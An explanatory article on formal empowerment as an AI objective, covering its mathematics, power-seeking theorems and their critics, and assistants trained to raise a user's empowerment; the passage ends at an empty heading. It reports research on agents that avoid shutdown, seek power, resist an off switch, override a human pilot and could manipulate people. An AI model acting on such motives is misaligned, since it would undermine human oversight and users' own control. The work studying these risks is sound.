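# Formal empowerment as an AI objective, and whether it measures people's real power over outcomes

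## What empowerment measures and how AI agents came to maximise it

In artificial intelligence and robotics, empowerment is a measure, in bits, of how much an agent can influence its own future. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a simulated animal, a robot or a person. The more distinguishable futures an agent can reliably bring about within a set number of steps, the higher its empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as a general-purpose motive for artificial agents. Other researchers have since applied it to people, and some now train assistants to raise a user's empowerment.

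Outside engineering, the word "empowerment" has older and looser meanings, which causes confusion. In the technical sense, empowerment is a number computed from a model of what actions do. Felt agency is a person's own sense of being able to influence what happens. Real capacity is what a person can actually bring about among the outcomes that matter to them. Any of the three can be high while another is low. A hotel guest who turns a thermostat dial wired to nothing may feel in control of the temperature but has no empowerment over it. A prisoner whose radio receives 1,024 stations has ten bits of empowerment over the loudspeaker, while a key to the cell door gives only one bit (door open or door shut) if we count one step ahead. Few people would conclude that the radio gives the prisoner more real capacity than the key.

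### From actions to bits

The calculation models an agent in a world that is in some state at each moment. The agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state, perhaps with some randomness. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's sensors may detect only part of the state.

Let $A$ stand for the action and $S$ for the sensor reading that follows. The entropy $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the reading before it arrives, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The conditional entropy $H(S|A)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who already knows the action. Mutual information is the difference:

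$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S|A)$$

Mutual information is the average number of bits you learn about one variable from knowing the other. It is high when the agent's actions lead to many different sensor readings and each action reliably produces its own reading.

Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. An agent that always presses the same button conveys nothing, however good the button. Communication engineers met the same problem with telegraph and telephone lines, and Claude Shannon's solution in 1948 was to hold the line fixed, let the frequencies of the input vary, and take the highest mutual information that any choice of frequencies achieves. This maximum is the channel capacity. Klyubin and colleagues treated the world itself as the line, with the agent's actions going in at one end and its own later sensor readings coming out at the other. For a sequence of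 $n$ actions starting from state $s$, the $n$-step empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n\,;\,S_n \mid s)$$

where $S_n$ is the sensor reading after the last action, and the maximum runs over all probability distributions on action sequences. The number $n$ is the horizon. The definition has barely moved in twenty years: *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) still states the objective as the capacity from a sequence of actions to a later observation.

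In a world without randomness, each action sequence has one outcome, so $H(S|A)$ is zero and the formula reaches its maximum when the agent spreads its choices evenly over the outcomes it can reach. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct sensor readings the agent can reach. For example, an agent on an open five-by-five grid might be able to step north, south, east or west or stay put, with a sensor that reports its cell. A step into the outer wall leaves the agent where it was.

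| Horizon | Centre: cells in reach | Centre: bits | Corner: cells in reach | Corner: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 5 | 2.32 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 2 steps | 13 | 3.70 | 6 | 2.58 |
| 4 steps | 25 | 4.64 | 15 | 3.91 |
| 8 steps | 25 | 4.64 | 25 | 4.64 |

At two steps there are 25 action sequences, but from the centre they end in only 13 cells, because sequences such as north-then-east and east-then-north lead to the same cell. In the last row, the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach every cell from any other, so the corner scores as well as the centre and the measure no longer distinguishes between positions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a review of the field's first eight years, call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another. They treat the right horizon as an open research question.

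The original definition measures an agent's influence on what its own sensors later detect, a detail that later writers often drop. If the same agent has a sensor that reports only its row, its one-step empowerment at the centre falls from 2.32 bits to 1.58, because it can no longer tell apart moving east, moving west and staying put, even though it can still move as before. This restriction makes sense for an artificial agent, because influence it cannot detect is of no use to it in choosing what to do. It is more of a problem for people, who have effects they never observe, on strangers and on the years after their death. A strictly sensor-based measure leaves those effects out.

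Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows about its situation. Suppose one button moves an agent left and another moves it right, and their effects are swapped in an identical-looking room. An agent that knows which room it is in has one bit of empowerment, but an agent that cannot tell, and is equally likely to be in either, has none, because each button moves it left half the time.

Noise lowers empowerment faster than it lowers the agent's success rate. Suppose each of two buttons leads to its own room, but one press in ten leads to the wrong room. If the agent uses both buttons equally often, the uncertainty about which room it will reach is one bit. Knowing which button it pressed reduces that uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so its empowerment is the difference, 0.53 bits. The agent still reaches the room it picked nine times out of ten, but it has lost almost half its empowerment.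 If five presses in ten lead to the wrong room, its empowerment is zero.

In most of the work that Salge and colleagues review, the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance and observes the result only at the end. They expected feedback along the way to make little difference in most scenarios, although they also report an example in which Philippe Capdepuy showed that it raises empowerment. A person walking through a crowd corrects course at every step, so calculating their empowerment from fixed sequences may understate what they can do.

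### How to compute the maximum

Counting no longer works when there is noise, so the usual tool is an algorithm that Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published independently in 1972. It starts by giving all actions equal probability. For each action, it computes how far the outcomes differ from the average outcome under the current mix, a quantity $d$ in bits. It multiplies the action's probability by $2^d$, rescales the probabilities to sum to one, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. This shifts probability from redundant actions to those with distinctive results. At the corner of the grid, three of the five actions (staying put and the two that run into walls) leave the agent where it is, so equal probabilities give only 1.37 bits. One round of reweighting gives each of the two real moves a probability of one third and splits the remaining third among the other three actions,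 which yields the true value of 1.58 bits.

Empowerment is hard to compute exactly because there are so many possible action sequences. Five actions over ten steps make nearly ten million, and each needs a probability for every outcome. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes channel capacity as "notoriously expensive to compute". Mohamed and Rezende took an important step towards larger problems in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015). Variational methods of this kind replace the exact quantity with a lower bound that a neural network can be trained to increase. One network proposes action sequences, and a second predicts which sequence the agent took from where it ended up. If the second network predicts well, the actions must have affected the outcome in identifiable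 ways, and its success rate gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A weak second network makes an agent look less empowered than it is, so a low estimate may reflect the network rather than the world.

### Effective empowerment

Empowerment concerns what an agent could do. Salge and colleagues are explicit that the maximum takes no account of the agent's actual behaviour: the distribution that achieves the capacity is a device for measuring the channel, and an agent need never act on it. Take away the maximum, put the agent's real policy $\pi$ in its place, and the result is a second quantity, effective empowerment:

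$$I_{\pi}(A\,;\,S \mid s)$$

Effective empowerment is the information that an agent's actions carry under the policy it actually follows. It can never exceed empowerment and can be much lower.

A person stands at the centre of the grid. If she picks among the five actions at random, her effective empowerment one step ahead is the full 2.32 bits. If she goes north half the time and stays put half the time, it is one bit. If she always goes north from that cell, it is zero, because her position already determines her move, and the move therefore adds no information about what follows. She has the same options in all three cases. A person whose state fully determines their action scores zero, however many options they have.

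This is an awkward property for a measure of power, because someone who knows exactly what she wants and goes straight for it scores as low as someone in chains, while someone who keeps wavering gets the highest score. The problem is smaller if the person's goals vary and the description of the state leaves them out. For example, if a commuter goes north to the office on half of all days and stays at home on the rest, an observer who knows her location but not her schedule sees one bit of variation. The score therefore depends on what the modeller includes in the state, and a fuller description of the person lowers it. Ordinary empowerment has the opposite problem, because it credits people with every possible sequence of actions, including those they would never think of.

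### Why researchers gave agents this motive

Engineers normally tell an artificial agent what to do by writing a utility function, a score for it to maximise. Klyubin and colleagues objected that someone has to design and adjust this function for each case, and they looked to animals, social life and games for something more general. Salge and colleagues give the example of a corkscrew. Most people would say it is better to own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they can say so without imagining their whole lives with and without it. They seem to value being prepared. Wealth, health and freedom from prison have the same appeal. Empowerment is an attempt to quantify preparedness, and because its formula is defined only in terms of actions and sensors, it applies equally to a bank balance, a chimpanzee's rank in its troop or the sugar around a bacterium.

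The biological hypothesis behind this is that evolution gives an animal feedback too rarely to teach it the right response to every situation, so it may have given animals a general preference for states in which they can do a lot. An artificial agent with this preference computes the empowerment it would have in each state it could move to next, and moves towards the highest. On the five-by-five grid with a two-step horizon, an agent that starts in a corner walks to the centre, where it has the most options. It then stays there without using them, because no neighbouring cell has higher empowerment.

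Klyubin and colleagues first demonstrated empowerment in a ten-by-ten maze. With a horizon of five steps, they found values between 3.46 and 5.52 bits, equivalent to 11 reachable cells in the worst positions and 46 in the best. Cells with high empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to all the other cells, including those far beyond the horizon, so a local calculation reflected something about the layout of the whole maze. Salge and colleagues caution that this cannot hold in general, because the environment may be different just past the horizon, and that nobody had worked out when it does hold.

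A second demonstration put a box in the middle of an open grid and varied what the agent could do with it. If the agent could push the box and see it, empowerment was highest near the box, because routes that end in the same cell can leave the box in different places. If the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment was the same everywhere, as it would be with no box. If the box could not be moved, it was only an obstacle, and empowerment was lower around it whether or not the agent could see it. The agent had no instruction to care about boxes, so its interest in objects it could manipulate, and its tendency to avoid getting stuck behind those it could not, came from the channel alone.

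These are toy worlds, and Salge and colleagues say that the work so far settles none of their hypotheses. They also note that an agent that maximises empowerment will not go to the state somebody wants it to reach unless that state is highly empowered. At the time of their review, experience with physical robots amounted to little more than a proof of principle on an AIBO, Sony's robot dog.

### The objection that such an agent seeks power

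An agent that always moves to where it can do the most appears to seek power. Salge and colleagues observe that zero empowerment is equivalent to death from the agent's point of view, and they consider the resulting aversion to death a natural feature of the motive. That is true of a simulated organism, but the same aversion is a hazard in a machine that its operators may need to switch off.

*Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* extended the calculation to continuous worlds with several agents and found that an agent loses empowerment when it interacts with another whose behaviour it cannot predict. The effect was benign in that study, where agents kept their distance and avoided collisions. But an agent could also restore its empowerment by making others more predictable, including humans, who are among the less predictable parts of most environments. Capdepuy's simulations of several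 agents in a shared world, summarised by Salge and colleagues, included cases where all the agents could have high empowerment together and others where one could gain only at another's expense.

One might reply that the trouble lies with this peculiar motive, and that an agent with an ordinary goal would be safer. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give reasons to doubt it. They study Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, in which a reward function assigns a number to each state and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 says how much later rewards count. Their measure of power, which they write POWER, is the average of how well an agent could do from a state across many possible reward functions:

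$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, $V^*_R$ is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy for $R$ earns, and the subtraction removes the current state's reward, which the agent cannot control. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a state with no exit scores 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one neighbouring state scores 2/3, the expected maximum of two random draws.

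Turner and colleagues' central result concerns an agent choosing between left and right, where the possible futures on the right include a copy of everything on the left, plus something more. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes right the better choice. So across all the ways of shuffling a given set of rewards among the states, at least as many favour right as favour left, and they prove that the same holds for POWER. A corollary covers shutdown, a state the agent can never leave, for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. If there are ten places where an agent could settle for good, and shutdown is one of them, then rewards drawn independently at random make shutdown the best choice only one time in ten. In Pac-Man, death leads to a single final screen and survival leads to thousands of configurations,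 so most reward functions favour staying alive, including the many that are unrelated to the game's score.

The result is not true by definition. Turner and colleagues construct a small world where one road keeps three final states open and another keeps only two. The road with more POWER is the best choice for just a third of random reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour. The proofs cover only optimal policies in finite worlds, whereas trained systems are seldom optimal and rarely see the whole state. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

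They also object to empowerment as a measure of power. It requires an arbitrary horizon, and in one of their examples a state's empowerment alternates between two values for odd and even horizons, so it never converges. It also measures only control over the last moment of the sequence. In another example, two states have the same empowerment at every horizon, although in one of them the agent can choose what happens along the way independently of where it ends up. They prefer to define power through goals, as do the later researchers who measure people's goal-attainment capability. But their measure, POWER, shares a weakness with empowerment, which they concede in an appendix. Some policy has the reader buying the winning lottery ticket, yet it would be odd to say that the reader therefore has the power to win the lottery. They propose evaluating the best policy that the agent actually knows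 about, a correction that the definition of empowerment does not include.

The philosopher David Thorstad has given the most sustained reply to these theorems. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he does not dispute the mathematics, but argues that what Turner and colleagues prove is far from establishing the conclusion others want to draw, that artificial agents are likely to disempower humanity permanently. Most people find money useful for most of their goals, but very few rob banks, because they also care about other things. Similarly, an agent may gain from keeping its options open without being willing to sacrifice everything else to do so. It might not even gain by disempowering people, since a world with fewer independent agents could offer fewer options.

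Thorstad also objects to the counting of reward functions. Designers choose a reward function rather than shuffling rewards at random, so the fact that most shufflings of a good reward function would be bad is little evidence about the one they pick. Someone who meets an old lady in the street could help, insult, mug or murder her, but the greater number of wicked options is no reason to expect one of them. Turner and colleagues had partly granted this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that it may be hard to find one that gives no bad incentive to seek power. Thorstad answers that this difficulty needs its own argument, and he seems right that the theorems do not supply one.

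His neatest example, Dreamland, replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states, each reachable from every other. The agent can enter the network but never leave, and does nothing there except count sheep. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. A sophisticated agent might see that all these states amount to the same thing, in which case counting states was a poor guide to its behaviour from the start. If it didn't, it would enter Dreamland, and there would be an easy way to contain it.

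Thorstad's arguments offer only limited reassurance about an agent that maximises its own empowerment. His point about designers counters the inference that an agent with a random goal would seek power. But the designer of an empowerment-maximising agent has chosen keeping options open as the goal, and has left out the competing concerns that stop most people from robbing banks. His point about degree still applies. The agent on the grid walks to the centre and stops, and how far a more capable one would go depends on its horizon, its sensors and what else is in its world.

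Dreamland traps an agent that maximises empowerment more reliably than it traps Turner's. If the agent has enough actions to move about in Dreamland and a sensor that can distinguish one sheep count from another, its empowerment there is a great many bits, and the formula has no term for whether any of them matter. That might reassure someone who has to contain the agent, but it should worry anyone who wants to use the same formula to look after a person, as the next research tried to do. Turner and colleagues cite simulations in which an agent that minimised a human player's empowerment became an adversary, and others in which agents that maximised it became helpful.

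## The case for raising a person's control without guessing their goals

An assistant usually has to infer a person's goal from what she does, and the case for empowerment starts from how easily that inference goes wrong. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that operates four doors. The person is heading for door C, but the robot wrongly concludes that she wants B. A robot that tried to raise her empowerment would open both B and C. It would leave A shut because A is too small for her to get through, and D shut because it leads to the same place as C. She could then go through C without the robot ever learning that it was the door she wanted.

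Most research on assistance has the machine guess the person's goals. In the standard framework, the assistance game, a person and a machine work towards a shared reward that only the person knows, and the machine learns about it by watching her. The usual technique, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function that would explain her behaviour. It needs a model of how people choose and a set of candidate goals, and either can be wrong. People make mistakes, so their actions are an imperfect guide to their aims, and watching someone for longer will not reveal a goal missing from the set. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) add that people may not know their own goals or may change them, and that a machine optimising a slightly wrong reward can do serious harm.

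The other half of the argument is that control helps with almost any goal. Turner and colleagues' theorems rest on the same idea, which was alarming there because it meant that a machine with almost any goal would have some reason to gain power. If mobility, tools and open doors are useful for most purposes, an assistant can provide them without knowing the person's goal. Myers and colleagues compare this to a good parent, who equips a child to make her own decisions instead of prescribing the best outcome for her. Du and colleagues also care whether the person acts for herself. If heavy objects block a hallway, for example, a robot could clear a path so that she can get through on her own, instead of carrying her to the far end.

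### A replacement for Asimov's laws

In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) asked what objective of this kind would suit a robot that lives or works with people. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require a robot to protect people from harm, obey them, and preserve itself when this conflicts with neither duty. Salge and Polani like these aims but doubt that anyone can define them for a robot in words. Lawyers still argue about what counts as harm, and a robot perceives the world so differently from a person that a verbal definition may not help it. They instead propose three channel capacities, which a robot could compute from a model of the effects of actions.

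| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose sensors | What it should secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | Person's | Person's | Protection from harm and obstruction |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | Person's | Robot's | A robot that stays within reach and responds reliably |
| Robot empowerment | Robot's | Robot's | Self-preservation |

In every row, the robot chooses its own actions to raise the number. One of their simulations shows how human empowerment can produce protective behaviour. A laser beam bars a person's way but does not hurt the robot, which can block it with its body. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because she can then walk past, and low when the robot stands right beside her and gets in her way. The robot therefore has reason both to shield her and to give her room, although nobody has told it what a laser is. It has an incentive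 to move towards the beam only when she is close enough to use the gap.

If the robot is far away, nothing it does affects a person's empowerment, so it has no reason to come back. Transfer empowerment, which measures how much one agent's actions influence the other, gives it a reason. Salge and Polani describe a dungeon game in which a computer-controlled companion did not follow the player down narrow corridors, because a corridor reduced its own options. It followed once the designers added a term for its influence on the player. For robots, they prefer to measure influence from the person to the robot, because control over a shared object is limited and they do not want to give a robot a reason to take it from her. In another simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see her. This raises transfer empowerment, because her movements now affect where the robot ends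 up. Any consistent response would have this effect, and she could learn to use it as a simple language of gestures.

Including the robot's own empowerment in the objective creates a conflict over who controls the off switch. In one simulation, the robot shuts down automatically when it gets too close to a person. It has zero empowerment inside that zone, so this term pushes it away from her. Transfer empowerment is highest at the edge of the zone, because she can stop or release the robot there by taking a step. The robot's behaviour therefore depends on how its designer weights the two terms.

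Salge and Polani recognize the problem of how to weight human empowerment against the other terms but do not solve it. A strict ranking with human empowerment on top would make the other terms irrelevant, because the robot can nearly always find some tiny gain for the person. A weighted sum allows trade-offs. With one, the companion in the dungeon game saved itself first, let the player take a minor hit, and then killed the player's attackers. They think a player might accept losing a life point to keep the companion alive. They also imagine a robot that can spare someone a scratch only by letting every robot on earth be destroyed, and suggest that accepting the scratch is better even for people, who would otherwise lose the robots' protection.

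They therefore conjecture that human empowerment alone would be enough if the robot looked far enough ahead. Such a robot would keep itself in working order and remain responsive because the person will need it later. If they are right, the robot does not need the separate drive to survive that makes an empowerment maximiser worrying. But they offer no proof, and they concede that the method suits short-term interactions best. A robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet or a fall, but it would see an environmental law only as a loss, since the law restricts what people can do today. They present the three quantities as secondary to whatever task the robot has, not as a complete ethics for robots.

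### Whether empowerment is almost all that alignment needs

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, goes much further. He argues that empowerment is almost all that is required for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He thinks a superhuman AI needs no detailed model of human values, because whatever people want in the long run, they will do best by first gaining health, wealth, knowledge and influence. Over a long enough period, the plan that maximises their empowerment would therefore also best serve their values. He sees curiosity, status and fun as rough guides to empowerment that evolution gave us. He thinks the values that depart furthest from empowerment, mostly those to do with sex, are the most likely to change as people themselves change, so it would be a mistake to fix them in a machine.

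Critics accepted much of the evolutionary story but not the conclusion. Evolution may have made people enjoy themselves because enjoyment tends to lead to empowerment, but that only explains how the desire arose. People want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves. An AI that treated both as means would pursue different things for people than they want for themselves. For example, it would help someone accumulate money but have no reason to let her spend it. The critics also pointed out that the values Cannell expects to drift are the ones that decide what kind of future people get. Finally, they described an AI that brainwashes a person into craving power so that she is better at acquiring it afterwards. The formula does not obviously count that against the AI.

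Cannell replied that he had meant the claim to be about evolution, and that empowerment stands in only for the long-term part of what people want. He said "almost" because an AI should learn their short-term wants directly, which he thinks is much easier. He also argued that an AI more capable than people could produce wealth itself, which would be more effective than brainwashing someone into becoming a better earner.

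The word "almost" understates this concession. People always feel pain and pleasure in the present, and every later moment becomes the present, so a longer horizon does not shrink the part of life that empowerment leaves out. To cover that part, the AI would have to infer what people want, which is the task that empowerment was supposed to avoid. His answer about brainwashing depends on brainwashing being inefficient, so he would need a different objection if it were the more efficient method.

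People also give up options on purpose. One critic mentioned tourists on a deep-sea submarine and protesters who volunteer to be tied to a tree, and another asked what the AI would do if someone chose to die after five hundred full years of life. Cannell answered that an AI devoted solely to that person's empowerment would not want them to give up, and that this counts in the theory's favour. He imagines a happy man, Bob, who becomes suicidal after a cosmic ray causes a brain tumour. The earlier Bob would certainly have wanted someone to prevent this. The example is persuasive because Bob's wish to die is a symptom of an injury, but it does not help with the submarine tourists, who want to take the trip for their own reasons. Myers and colleagues give a more ordinary example of the same difficulty. Having a child limits where a couple can go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that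 gets in the way of parenthood for that reason.

### AvE: adding control to the reward

Researchers who built assistants took a more modest approach than Cannell's and dropped the robot's own empowerment from the objective. Du and colleagues trained theirs by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward. They added the person's empowerment to the reward the assistant would otherwise have received:

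$$R(s_a,s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a,s_h) + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the person. The original reward covers things that don't depend on her particular goal, such as avoiding collisions. The coefficient $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets how much her control counts.

Exact empowerment takes too long to compute while a person is waiting, so the program uses a proxy in live use. It simulates a handful of random action sequences from the current state, records where each one ends, and takes the variance of the end points. It treats higher variance as more control. For a simulated pendulum, the proxy peaks at the upright position, as empowerment does.

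The variance proxy can also be misleading. Unlike mutual information, it doesn't subtract the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, so gusts of wind that scatter the end points would look like control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes the noise is the same everywhere and weak compared with the effects of actions. Variance also depends more on how far apart the reachable positions are than on how many there are. Suppose one person can reach only positions 0 and 10 on a line, and her random end points are split evenly between them. Their variance is 25, and her empowerment is one bit. Someone who can reach all eleven positions from 0 to 10 with equal ease has a variance of only 10, although her empowerment is 3.46 bits.

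In Du and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated person headed for a goal square on a grid but could not move the heavy blocks around her. An assistant could move the blocks but could not see the goal. A rival assistant inferred the goal by updating the probability of each candidate as the person moved. The researchers ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not arrived after 1,000 steps. They averaged the number of steps over successful trials only.

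| Assistant | Trapped in a corner: success | Steps | Trapped in the centre: success | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal among them | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |
| Proxy | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |

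Goal inference was faster when it worked, but it failed when the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person then stood waiting beside the block, the assistant learned nothing new from her waiting, and neither did anything useful until time ran out. A better inference method might have learned something from her standing still there, so some of the failures are specific to this program. Du and colleagues conclude that an assistant should infer the goal when there are few candidates and the list is right. They suggest combining the two approaches, since an empowerment-based assistant would have moved the block.

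They then tested the proxy on people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most beginners crash. A copilot program received the player's commands and could override them. Its input included the last 20 commands but not the location of the flags. Its original reward depended on landing in the right place, so its training used the player's goal even though the program was never given that goal as input. They tested whether adding a bonus for the player's control to this reward would improve the results.

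Twenty participants played 50 games with each of two copilots, one trained with the bonus and one without, and did not know how they differed. On average, they landed successfully in 17% of games without the bonus and 33% with it, a significant difference (p < 0.0001). They also agreed more strongly that the copilot trained with the bonus made parts of the task easier. Their ratings of their own control rose from 3.6 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, but that difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions. According to their comments, the copilot steadied the craft but reduced their sideways control, a trade-off most of them could use to their advantage. A simulated pilot that issued a wrong command 30% of the time landed successfully in 8.5% of games without the bonus and 30.7% with it, but one that kept repeating its last command did not improve.

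These results depended on a small coefficient. When Du and colleagues increased it too far, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft can go almost anywhere from the air but has no options left once it lands. The player therefore always had landing as a future option, but the copilot never let her land. Cannell has replied that the game's horizon is too short to show what empowerment recommends. If fuel were limited and a crash meant death, landing safely would leave the pilot with more options later. That is true, but the copilot would still let her land only when landing was good for her future options.

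### Learning which of a person's actions matter

Random simulation becomes less useful as the world gets more complicated. Myers and colleagues replaced it with a method that learns from experience, and they replaced empowerment with effective empowerment, because an assistant can observe only what people do and not everything they might do. They also changed the horizon. Instead of looking a fixed number of steps ahead, they pick a future state at random, with nearer states more likely. The parameter $\gamma$ controls how far they look, and a value of 0.9 gives an average of about ten steps. The assistant tries to maximise

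$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a^H_t\,;\,s^+\mid s_t)\right]$$

where $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the person and the assistant, $a^H_t$ is the person's action at time $t$, and $s^+$ is the future state. The sum matters because it lets the assistant accept less control for the person now if that leads to more control later.

Estimating $I$ without a model of the world is difficult. Their solution uses contrastive learning, which trains a neural network to tell true pairs from mismatched ones.

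1. The person and the assistant act together for a while, and the program stores each state, both their actions, and a state that came later.
2. Three networks turn this record into lists of numbers. One, $\phi$, takes the present state and both actions. Another, $\phi'$, takes the present state and the assistant's action but not the person's. The last, $\psi$, takes the later state.
3. Training adjusts the networks until $\phi$ and $\phi'$ each match a present situation with the later state that really followed it, out of a batch of others. The score for a match is an inner product, the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in two lists.
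4. After enough training, the score from $\phi$ approximates the logarithm of how much likelier the later state is, given both actions, than it is in general. The score from $\phi'$ does the same without the person's action.
5. The program subtracts one score from the other. How common the later state is in general cancels out, which leaves the logarithm of the ratio that mutual information averages, plus a constant that makes no difference to what is best.
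6. That difference becomes the assistant's reward. The assistant improves its policy by reinforcement learning, and the cycle starts again.

In the earlier example, each of two buttons leads to the wrong room one press in ten. If a person uses both equally often, each room has a probability of 0.5 before we know which button she pressed, and 0.9 if she pressed the button for that room. When the button works, the assistant's reward is $\log_2(0.9/0.5)$, or 0.85 bits. When it fails, the reward is $\log_2(0.1/0.5)$, or −2.32 bits. The average over many presses is 0.53 bits, which matches her empowerment, and we can calculate it without knowing which room she wanted.

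Myers and colleagues first tried the method on harder versions of the block-moving grid. With two blocks, it eventually matched AvE but learned more slowly. With more blocks, up to ten, it earned considerably more reward than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They then tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes in a shared kitchen. A program trained to imitate human players took the person's role. The table gives the average score in three kitchens.

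| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | AvE | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The new method was best in all three kitchens, but the inferred-reward method was a weak baseline. It barely beat random moves in one kitchen and lost to them in the other two. The results are evidence that effective empowerment can help where one inference program fails, but they don't show how it would compare with one that works well.

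In one episode, the ring-shaped kitchen had two pots, one empty and one nearly full. The trained assistant waited until the simulated person put an onion in the empty pot, then added another to the same pot. Filling the other pot might have produced a soup sooner, but adding to the one she had chosen increased the effect of what she had just done.

The assistant performed far worse when Myers and colleagues made it greedy, so that it took whichever action empowered the person most at that moment, than when it also weighed later steps ($\gamma = 0.9$). They also offer a theorem that relates their objective to the reward people obtain, under strong assumptions about their goals. They acknowledge that the assistant must be able to see the person's actions and share her view of the state, that it has to learn by trial and error, and that they had not tested it with real people.

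### Empower: finish the obvious and stop

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A programmer often accepts a large block of suggested code, then has to find and fix the one place where the assistant made a wrong assumption. The researchers wanted their method, Empower, to produce an assistant that writes the routine part and stops where the programmer has a decision to make.

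A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Empower uses these probabilities to decide where suggestions should end. It takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point, and measures how much of what came next a model could have predicted. If $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text before the cut, the assistant learns to write the next $i^*$ tokens, where

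$$i^* = \max\{\,i : -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta\,\}$$

Here $\hat{\pi}$ is the probability the model assigns to the next $i$ tokens together, and $\eta$ is a threshold the researchers choose. The rule keeps the longest continuation whose probability is above $2^{-\eta}$. In their simulations $\eta$ was 0.32, so the probability had to be at least 0.80. Suppose the model assigns the next four tokens probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95, but only 0.6 to the fifth, where the programmer chose between two algorithms. The product is 0.89 after four tokens and 0.54 after five, so the assistant learns to write four and leave the fifth to her.

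With this method, nobody has to rate suggestions or state their goals. The model that estimates predictability receives only the code written so far, not the programming problem.

The connection with empowerment comes through a bound. Let $\ell^H_{n+1}$ be the token the person writes next and $\ell^+$ the future text. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so her effective empowerment can start from the uncertainty about her action:

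$$I(\ell^H_{n+1};\ell^+\mid\ell_{1:n}) = H(\ell^H_{n+1}\mid\ell_{1:n}) - H(\ell^H_{n+1}\mid\ell^+,\ell_{1:n}) \le H(\ell^H_{n+1}\mid\ell_{1:n})$$

Entropy is never negative, so leaving out the second term can only make the total larger. If we can predict her next token, the entropy on the right is close to zero, and her choice of token can carry little information about the future. Ellis and colleagues conclude that she loses almost nothing if the assistant writes that token for her.

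The researchers cannot compute the entropy of the programmer's choice because they do not know the probabilities with which she chooses. They estimate it from the one token that appears in the program, as $-\log_2\hat{\pi}$, and acknowledge that the estimate is rough. If programmers choose one option 90% of the time and another 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits, but a single program yields an estimate of either 0.15 bits or 3.32. The estimate is too low for nine programs in ten, which makes the choice look more predictable than it is.

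The method also looks only one action ahead. Ellis and colleagues state that their objective is that of Myers and colleagues with $\gamma = 0$, so it covers only the effect of the person's next token. This choice is surprising given the poor results of the greedy assistant in the grid, although the tasks are very different. Empower does not measure whether its suggestion leaves the programmer with more influence afterwards. It removes steps in which she has little influence, on the assumption that the remaining steps are the ones that matter.

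The rule can also end a suggestion where the person has no real decision to make, because small uncertainties accumulate across tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.98, the product reaches the 0.80 threshold after about eleven tokens, even in the middle of a routine passage. Because the threshold partly acts as a limit on length, it is important to compare Empower with assistants that simply make short suggestions.

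### Simulated programmers and real ones

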